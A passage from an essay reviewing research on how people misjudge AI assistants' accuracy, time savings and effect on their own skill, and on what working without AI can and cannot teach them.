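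In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then settled on a final answer. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over these rounds. Teams could choose their AI teammates before each game, so some of the improvement may have come from better choices, but choosing well also requires learning which AIs to trust. The players were motivated experts who were scored and saw their results immediately, so the tournament shows what people can learn in good conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may wait years for a result and still not know what caused it.

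### Trusting the AI too little

The trivia teams more often went wrong by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of cases. Teams did worst when they had a wrong answer and one of their two AIs gave the same wrong answer while the other gave the correct one. They then failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation.

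Under-reliance can cause more errors than over-reliance when an AI is fairly accurate. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They correctly accepted or rejected the advice in 64% of trials, whereas accepting all of it would have been correct in 75%.

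Users could tell wrong advice from right to some extent, overriding 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, but not well enough to justify overriding so often. The version of the system that showed the most information about its advice led users to accept more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice, so it increased their trust in the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

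Experience in a field doesn't reliably help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. In three of the versions that showed AI suggestions, the tutors were more likely than the public to get a question wrong when the AI had it right. Tutors have more reason than laypeople to trust their own judgement, and they sometimes trust it when they shouldn't.

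One strange mistake can also put people off a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers parents mostly rate as highly useful. Half saw mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other half saw odder mistakes, more like answering that question by recommending a brand of baby food. Other parents had judged both kinds of answer equally useless.

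The odd answers lowered parents' belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more understandable mistakes did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the odd answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more understandable mistakes. Few parents in either group went on to use Dewey, about 6 in the first and 15 in the second.

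## What users believe about time saved and their own ability

People also often misjudge how much time and effort an AI saves them and how well they would do without it. Both should be easier to judge than how often the AI is right, since anyone can look at a clock or take a test.

### Seconds saved on small tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medallists or summarising a short article. In their first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with an optional chatbot just below the answer box, and used it for 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33% of them. For five of the tasks, about 2% of this second group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people who did the task used it.

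Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. That may be right, but the 33% comes from asking people what they would prefer, which isn't quite a forecast. Because a chat box was next to the question, some people may also have used it out of curiosity or to double-check an answer, and the researchers counted both as use.

The second study gives stronger evidence. In it, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take with and without AI. The study then randomly assigned 1,001 people, including about 300 of those who had made predictions, to do the tasks either with AI or alone.

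| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

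People knew roughly how long the task would take them without AI, but with AI they took twice as long as they had predicted. They spent 49 seconds on the prompt, longer than they had predicted for the whole task, even though they pasted 41% of their prompts from the instructions. They correctly predicted how little effort using AI would take, but overestimated how hard the task would be without it.

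Someone who does small jobs like these without AI for a day will probably find them less of a strain than they feared, but they will learn little about how much time AI saves, because they already know how long the jobs take them alone. To correct their estimate of the time saved, they would have to time themselves with the AI. Just using it may not be enough, since in a third study people who had recently done two tasks with AI had a more inflated view of its speed. Newport's engineer is in a different position, because few people know how long a week's worth of programming would take them by hand.

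The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A better model wouldn't have saved people the 49 seconds of prompting, though a tool that reads the document itself might. The numbers don't apply to tasks that take hours, because a minute of prompting adds little to their length.

### Programmers' estimates

The best-known evidence on longer tasks is a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, with AI use allowed on a random selection of tasks. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The programmers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*).

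These programmers had done some tasks without AI and recorded how long their tasks took, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. AI-free tasks may therefore fail to correct even beliefs about time, though they seem well suited to doing so. One reason may be that programming tasks, like briefing notes, vary so much that a few comparisons can't reveal a modest difference.

People may also mistake ease for speed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI made the tasks feel easier but hardly changed how long they took. If AI also made the programmers' work less tiring, the work could have seemed shorter to them, but this is a guess that the trial can't confirm.

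METR's earlier finding of a slowdown is now dated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 newcomers took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include no effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

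Any voluntary scheme of AI-free tasks could have the same problem. The people who think most highly of the tool are the least willing to compare their work with and without it, even though they would learn the most from doing so if they are wrong.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Both could be true, because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time on something that may not matter much.

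Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the latest measurement, a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the pilot had no group working without AI.

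If tools keep improving at roughly this rate, a user's belief about time saved can become true without the user learning anything. For example, a programmer who thought in early 2025 that AI made her 20% faster was probably wrong, but she may well be right if she still thinks so in late 2026.

### Knowing how good one is

People who know how good they are at a task benefit more from using an AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

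The researchers measured self-knowledge by the gap between each person's average confidence and how often they were right on the photographs they judged alone. Among people of equal ability, the AI helped those with smaller gaps more. An improvement of one standard deviation in self-knowledge went with a 20% larger benefit.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose Emma and Frank each get 60% of the photographs right, the AI gets 75% right, and they both know the AI's accuracy. Emma also knows her own accuracy, so she takes the AI's answer whenever they disagree and ends up at 75%. Frank thinks he is right 85% of the time, so he keeps his own answers and stays at 60%. Real participants could move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, so the actual differences were smaller.

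People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI, but low performers also tended to misjudge their ability more. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone had known their own ability, the AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much as it did. The researchers couldn't assign self-knowledge at random, so some of its apparent benefit may come from other qualities, such as carefulness.

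The participants never learned which of their answers were right, so Frank could judge 80 faces without AI and still believe in his 85%. An AI-free task can only show people how good they are if they find out how they did. Someone who writes a strategy paper alone, for instance, may need a colleague to mark it.

AI help can also change how people rate themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first experiment, with 200 people, those who asked for the AI's advice tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. In the second, 300 people were randomly assigned to get advice or not, and getting it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

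The researchers had deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. They were also more confident. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because they were asked how confident they had been in planning that event, and they had planned it with help. It would be a mistake if they felt equally confident about planning an event alone.

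Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how misleading assisted work can be as a guide to skill. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last stages. In the second stage, which lasted 20 minutes, two of the three groups could spend a little of their bonus on a hint from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct place of one object.

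The researchers then used people's performance in the second stage to predict their performance in the last. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute, or about 6%, for people who had bought hints, and slightly too low for the others. This error came from a statistical model, and the participants may not have made it themselves. But a teacher or an employer who judged people's skill by what they do with AI would err in the same direction.

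The mistake can be larger at work. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. When the lawyers later did a task without AI, the seniors got most of the benefit, and the juniors showed no average gain. A partner who saw only the AI-assisted drafts might have thought the juniors were learning fastest.

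### Whether AI builds skill or erodes it

Telling whether people misjudge AI's effect on their skill requires knowing the actual effect, and experiments have found both losses and gains.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Riva and colleagues, those who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the rest.

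Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half of the students were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On an AI-free test immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this result is less certain because chance alone would produce a lead that large 5% to 10% of the time.

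In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also found a gain, and a more surprising one. They taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing, then had most of them practise by rewriting a cover letter. Those who practised with an AI tool that rewrote the letter for them typed only about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters when they no longer had the tool. The next day, the average person who had practised with AI still did better than about two-thirds of those who had practised alone.

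Whether people gain or lose seems to depend mostly on whether they use AI to understand the work or to avoid doing it. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who had it write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but when they worked alone a week later, they did no better and perhaps slightly worse. Students who used it mainly for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay, but they scored higher on the first test and probably on the later one too. Only about half a dozen students left all the work to the AI, so this comparison would be weak on its own.

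Other studies mostly agree. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked the AI assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so perhaps the more motivated ones asked for explanations. But Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments in which researchers steered a randomly chosen group towards using AI to learn. In one of these, a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, the AI tutor withheld answers. In four of the six experiments, that group scored higher on later tests.

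How much time people save may matter too. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which AI users who rushed through their homework accounted for most of the loss in exam results. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students. If this is typical, people who are pleased with how much time AI saves them may be learning the least. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, students with and without AI studied for about the same time, which probably made the results look better than they would in a normal term.

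People who practised writing cover letters with the tool learned even though it did the whole job. They had just been taught the principles that the tool applied, so its letter was a worked example of the lesson. In a later experiment, people who only read such a letter improved as much as people who practised with the tool.

The AI group was also compared with a weak alternative, since people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. A programmer who works alone at least finds out when the code fails. The graders scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool was built to apply. The AI group's advantage was smaller when other judges picked which applicant to interview, with 54% choosing letters from the AI group and 50% choosing letters from people who had practised alone.

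### What people think AI does to their skill

At the end of their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate their score on the last test and what they would have scored in the other group. They used the answers to calculate how much each student thought AI had helped, or would have helped.

| | Effect of AI on the later test score |
|---|---|
| Predicted by students who had no AI | 25.5 points |
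| Predicted by students who were allowed AI | 3.0 points |
| Measured | 3.9 points |

Students who had studied, written two essays and taken every test without AI overestimated its benefit more than sixfold. Working without AI could have taught them something about their own ability, but not how much better they would have done with it. They also underestimated their own performance, guessing that they had got 38% of the last test right when the average was 51%.

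On average, students who were allowed AI estimated its effect on themselves almost correctly. This doesn't show that each student knew the effect, because many answered that AI had made no difference, and a few high guesses could have brought the average close to the measured figure. The same students estimated the effect on others in the experiment at 11.2 points, almost three times the measured figure.

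Other people make the opposite mistake. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 28 that Lira and colleagues ran with the polling company Gallup, 62% agreed that AI makes people learn less. The researchers also described their cover-letter experiment to 150 people and asked which kind of practice would teach the most. About 65% wrongly ranked practising alone above practising with AI. They reasoned that less effort means less learning, which is often true, but they didn't account for how much people can learn from a good example.

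People who have learned something with AI don't seem to notice. Participants who had practised with the writing tool wrote better letters than the others did, but rated their skill and their learning about the same. Lira and colleagues take this as good news because it means the tool didn't give people an illusion of mastery, but it also means the participants were unaware of a real gain. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had been allowed AI scored higher on the first test but rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the other students did.

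Users mostly don't know what AI does to their skill, and it would be wrong to say that they generally overrate or underrate the effect. Their guesses vary with whom researchers ask and how they word the question, and probably reflect general opinions about AI more than anything people have noticed in themselves. There is less evidence about whether people notice a loss. The studies of the patent lawyers and of Shen and Tamkin's programmers show that AI users can fall behind or fail to gain skill, but not whether they noticed.

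Regular tests without AI would show people whether their skill is rising or falling, but not what it would have been if they had never used AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who couldn't get hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute between the first stage and the last, while people who could get them cheaply improved by 1.32. The evidence for that difference is weak, but if it is real, the hints slowed people's improvement. Someone in the cheap-hint group who compared her scores would still most likely have seen an improvement, and might have credited the AI.

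## What changes when people must work without AI

Helen, a trainee at an insurance company, decides whether to pay claims, usually with advice from an AI assistant. One day a month she has to work without it. What she can learn from that day depends on what she finds out afterwards.

If Helen clears a day's claims without the assistant, she learns how long they take her and how tired they leave her. If her supervisor marks her decisions, she also learns how often she is right on her own. If she gives the same claims to the assistant the next morning, she learns how often its decisions differ from hers. She still doesn't know how often the assistant is wrong. Her supervisor could tell her by marking the assistant's decisions too, but that doesn't require her to work alone.

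### How much a novice learns from disagreement

The more mistakes an assistant makes, the more often its answers should differ from those of someone who is usually right. But Helen is still learning the job, so many of the differences come from her own mistakes.

Suppose each claim has only two possible answers, Helen gets 70% right, the assistant gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The assistant alone is right on 24% of claims (30% × 80%) and Helen alone on 14% (70% × 20%), so they disagree on 38%. The table adds a better assistant and an experienced colleague.

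| How often they disagree | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Helen (right 70% of the time) | 38% | 32% |
| Her colleague (right 95% of the time) | 23% | 9.5% |

The better assistant makes only a quarter as many mistakes, yet Helen disagrees with it almost as often as with the other one. To tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error, she would have to compare about 680 claims, while her colleague would need about 75. Someone who was guessing would disagree with any assistant half the time, and so could never tell them apart.

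Helen also needs to know how often she is right herself, and marked work would correct her if she misjudged it. If she thinks she is right 80% of the time, she will take 38% disagreement to mean that the assistant is right only 70% of the time. If she thinks she is right 60% of the time, she will expect even a perfect assistant to disagree with her on 40% of claims, so this one will look flawless.

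Some of the assistant's errors don't show up as disagreements. Helen and the assistant are both wrong on 6% of claims, and she will probably take their agreement as confirmation. In every 100 claims, she would then miss six of the assistant's 20 errors, while her colleague would miss only one.

Assuming that Helen's mistakes are independent of the assistant's is optimistic if she learned the job from it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues, in which trainees practised with an AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one type. When they later worked alone, they got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for trainees who had never had the AI. On ambiguous cases they hadn't seen before, they chose the answer in line with the AI's mistake 76% of the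 time, compared with 39% for the others.

If Helen's colleague had adopted a quarter of the assistant's errors in this way, she would disagree with the weaker assistant on 19% of claims instead of 23%. She would then estimate its accuracy at 84%, when it is really 80%.

Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation of AI agents in which less skilled workers' trust rose more after using them. They suggest that trust may grow fastest among the people least able to judge the agents. The larger rise may also have been justified, since the weakest quarter of workers outperformed the agent alone in only 27% of comparisons, compared with 74% for the strongest quarter.

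### Working alone for a few minutes

Yu and colleagues tested whether working alone affects how much people use AI afterwards. In their third study, they randomly assigned 592 people to five groups. Two groups had to use AI for two small tasks, which were easy for one group and harder for the other. Two more groups did easy or harder tasks without AI. The fifth, a control group, filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use a chatbot.

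People who had been made to use AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had been made to work without it. Those who had worked without AI later used it about as much as the control group, whether their first tasks had been easy or hard. The gap therefore seems to arise because using AI leads people to use it again, not because working without it reduces later use.

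A day without an assistant might still interrupt the habit of someone who would otherwise have used it all day, and so reduce their use the next morning, even if they learned nothing from working alone. If working alone had taught people something that made AI less attractive, they should have used it less than people who had only answered questions about their personality.

People who started with AI overestimated its speed more than those who first worked independently. This could also be because using AI made the first group's beliefs less accurate, rather than because independent work made the second group's more accurate. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how much effort they thought AI saved.

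Yu and colleagues didn't measure how accurate people thought the AI was, and on tasks this easy they probably saw few mistakes anyway.

### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first part of the session. It then disappeared without warning, and they did three more problems alone. The others worked without AI throughout.

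Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the results, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. These are the results for the last three problems:

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
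| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by asking the AI. The second experiment excluded people based on a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping also shrank, to a size that chance could easily produce.

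Most of the harm was among people who had asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly done this solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI, and those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. The groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gap.

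Participants had a fair chance to learn about their own ability, because the screen showed the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer. But someone who skips a problem doesn't find out whether she could have solved it, so a person who skips fractions because she believes she can't do them gets no evidence against that belief. If using AI makes people quicker to give up, it may also make an AI-free task less informative for the people who most need the information.

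Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rarely struggle with a problem may never learn what they are capable of, and that quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them.

The experiments couldn't have corrected overconfidence in the AI's outputs either, because participants were right to trust those outputs completely. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solution to every problem so that its answers would be accurate.

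Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a training experiment with a game, in which students who could use AI on demand were still at a disadvantage weeks after training ended. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, said the students understood that overusing the AI would hurt their learning, but "they clicked anyway" when they reached a difficult position.

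### An exam without AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school experiment of this kind. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without AI, books or notes. Some classes practised with textbooks and their notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and some with a version that gave hints but not the answer.

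The pupils with textbooks averaged 28% on the practice problems and 32% on the exam. Compared with them, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored about 14 points higher in practice but 5 points lower on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 36 points higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

An early draft of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse or learned less than they would have otherwise. Those with the hint-giving version thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they hadn't. The researchers asked them at the end of each session, just after they had worked alone on problems very like the ones they had practised.

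The evidence that the ordinary chatbot hurt pupils' learning has since weakened. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data, taking into account that the experiment assigned whole classes to each version and that only 13 of the 44 classes had the ordinary chatbot. Six of those 13 had teachers with no class in either of the other groups. With methods suited to so few classes, the effect on exam scores could be anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 1.5. Pupils who noticed no loss may therefore have lost little or nothing.

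The evidence for the other misjudgement is stronger. In the reanalysis, the effect of the hint-giving version on exam scores was between a loss of about four points and a gain of about three. Pupils who still thought after the exam that it had helped them a lot were almost certainly wrong.

There are good reasons it didn't. The pupils probably hadn't seen their marks when they answered. Even with their marks, they would have needed the other classes' results to judge how the chatbot had affected their own.

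The exam was also a poor way to find out how accurate the chatbot was, although its errors were common. When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, reports that most pupils simply asked for the answer, and that they copied wrong answers without fully understanding them.

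Each exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems, so a pupil who solved it alone might have realised that the chatbot's method had been wrong. But average scores were around 30%, so few pupils could have found the error this way.

### Four days without ChatGPT

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea kept diaries while giving up AI assistants for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher. The researchers collected 200 entries and interviewed all ten participants afterwards.

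The participants had often underestimated how long their work would take without AI, and some rearranged their schedules or worked late. The time it takes to research a piece of equipment or prepare a lesson is harder to predict than the time for the tiny tasks Yu and colleagues used, particularly for someone who hasn't done such work alone for months.

So the four days probably did correct some beliefs about time, by showing these people that AI had been saving them more time than they realised. A manager who introduces AI-free days to make staff less attached to their assistants might get the opposite result.

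Several participants also found that they understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and said that with AI they tended to accept an answer without following every step. A person who notices this might start checking more, even if their opinion of the AI's accuracy stays the same. Because Oh and colleagues didn't follow the participants' later use of AI, we can't tell whether any of them started checking more.

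The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. All ten said that AI had got in the way of developing their skills, but some didn't want to do anything about it. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She said ChatGPT helped her so well that "I don't think I really have the will to learn it either".

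Another student had decided that learning to write code entirely by herself wasn't worth the time, because she was a researcher, not a developer, and never expected to have to do it. She may be right, depending on how often the AI gets her code wrong and whether she would notice. She learned nothing new about either from four days without the AI. If she overrates its accuracy, she will undervalue the skill for the same reason Clare undervalued practice.

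The participants avoided some of the work that would have taught them most. The student who couldn't code said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Others put tasks off until they could use AI again, or accepted a lower standard. METR's programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. People who choose their own tasks for an AI-free day will tend to pick the ones where they miss the AI least, and will then underestimate how much they depend on it.

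With ten participants, the study can't show how common these experiences are. Oh and colleagues chose people who depended on AI, and those who use it less might find four days without it uneventful.

### What outages, bans and contests show about skill

Larger studies have used existing records to see how people perform without AI. Riva and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. When the assistant went down, the agents kept part of that gain, so they had apparently learned something from using it.

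Doctors may have lost skill after clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, according to a study that Riva and colleagues also cite. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared different patients before and after the change, so the AI may not have caused the drop.

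Researchers could see the fall because they had 1,443 examinations to compare. An individual doctor would struggle to see it in her own work. Even if her detection rate had dropped by the same amount, comparing 100 examinations from before with 100 from after would show no fall about one time in six. She also wouldn't know about the growths she had missed. She could do AI-free examinations every week and still believe her skill was unchanged.

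Italy provided a much larger test when it banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers there with those in France and Portugal, using the records of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. During the ban, Italian developers' coding activity fell by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more.

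Bonabi and colleagues treat the use of new languages as a measure of learning. It may be one, but ChatGPT can also write code in a language the user hardly knows, so some of the drop could be developers finding out what they couldn't do alone. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, and less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT.

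The ban, like the London Underground strike, temporarily forced many people to change their routine. The strike study tracked commuters afterwards to see who kept the new route. But GitHub's records don't show who used ChatGPT, so they can't show whether any Italian developers decided they preferred to work without it, or trusted it less when it returned.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody stops people from using AI. Some also entered two international student contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

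Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who hadn't entered the supervised contests, those with stronger signs improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Their ratings rose by about 18 points less for each standard deviation increase in these signs, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had entered, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

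In the collegiate contest, people who had started programming on the site in the AI era and had shifted further towards this style of practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao interprets this as a result of the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so screen out people who have AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to help them practise.

The evidence for this is indirect. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, and better programmers score higher. But improvement alone should produce the same pattern among people who started before AI, and the link was weaker among them. The contests may also change how people practise. Someone who knows she will have to compete without AI has a reason to learn to work without it, however accurate she thinks it is.

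A contestant's result gives her an honest measure of her own skill, but not of the AI she practised with.

### The belief that nobody measured

Judging by their main reports, none of these studies asked people how accurate they thought an AI was both before and after a period without it. Some measured performance or activity, and others asked about time, effort or learning. The claim that working without AI leaves overconfidence in its outputs largely intact is therefore still a prediction.

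The prediction would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask users of an assistant how often it is right on their kind of work, have a random half of them work without it for two weeks, and then ask everyone again. They would also have to grade a sample of the assistant's answers to tell whether a changed estimate was more accurate. If the prediction is correct, the estimates of people who worked without the assistant should hardly change on average.

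Recording how much each group checks afterwards would be useful, because that could change even if their opinion of the assistant didn't, as it could for Anna. People might also check less because they are relieved to have the assistant back.

### Which belief each rule could correct

Several fields already have rules that limit AI or other automation, mostly to protect or measure skill. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot as little as possible, after finding that they relied on it too much. Flying by hand keeps pilots in practice and shows them how well they can still do it, but not how often the autopilot fails.

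Yao cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee that suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it. A student who gets 85% on assignments written with AI and 50% on an exam that bans it has good reason to doubt that she could have written the assignments without AI. The comparison is rough, because exams differ from assignments in other ways, but it could correct a belief about her ability that neither mark would correct by itself.

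Employers could give applicants a similar test. It would show the employer who can do the work without AI, but an applicant who is told only that someone else got the job would learn almost nothing, even about her own ability.

Riva and colleagues propose that people who are still building a skill should try a task themselves before turning to AI. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to testing the AI, because people have their own answer to compare with the AI's. But learners can conclude the least from a disagreement, though the rule may still be good for them as practice. An expert who followed it would learn more about the AI, especially if she wrote down her answers first and counted the disagreements.

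On a regular day without AI, office workers mainly learn how much time and effort their work takes without it, and they learn less if they can save the awkward jobs for the next morning. An employer who wants staff to find out what they can still do would do better to choose tasks at random for them to do without AI and have someone mark the results. Helen's supervisor could pick 20 claims a month this way. After a year, Helen would know her accuracy without AI to within about six percentage points.

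## Feedback that leaves the AI in place

Each month, Helen's supervisor could mark 20 of the assistant's decisions instead of 20 of Helen's. After a year, the marks would show how often the assistant is right, to within about five percentage points. This kind of outcome feedback let students tell a good chatbot from a bad one in experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Other measures leave the AI in place too, but they give users different information, and some give them none about the AI.

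### Feedback on one's own use

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether people would practise more if they could see how much work they were handing over. In August 2026, they had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One group had no AI during practice either. The other four had an assistant that gave hints, and full answers only on request. Of these four, one got feedback, one got a reward, one got both and one got neither.

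The feedback was a short note after each problem describing how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and one thing to notice about their own understanding. A note might point out that the assistant had produced the working, so the person had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. The notes never told anyone to use the assistant less. In the reward groups, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no more than a hint, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth any money.

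| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of getting a test question right by 1.51. On average, requests for full answers fell by about five percentage points and test scores rose by about five. The evidence is modest, because the true ratios could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.00 for full answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test questions. The reward had no detectable effect on either outcome, though it made people use the assistant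 less overall.

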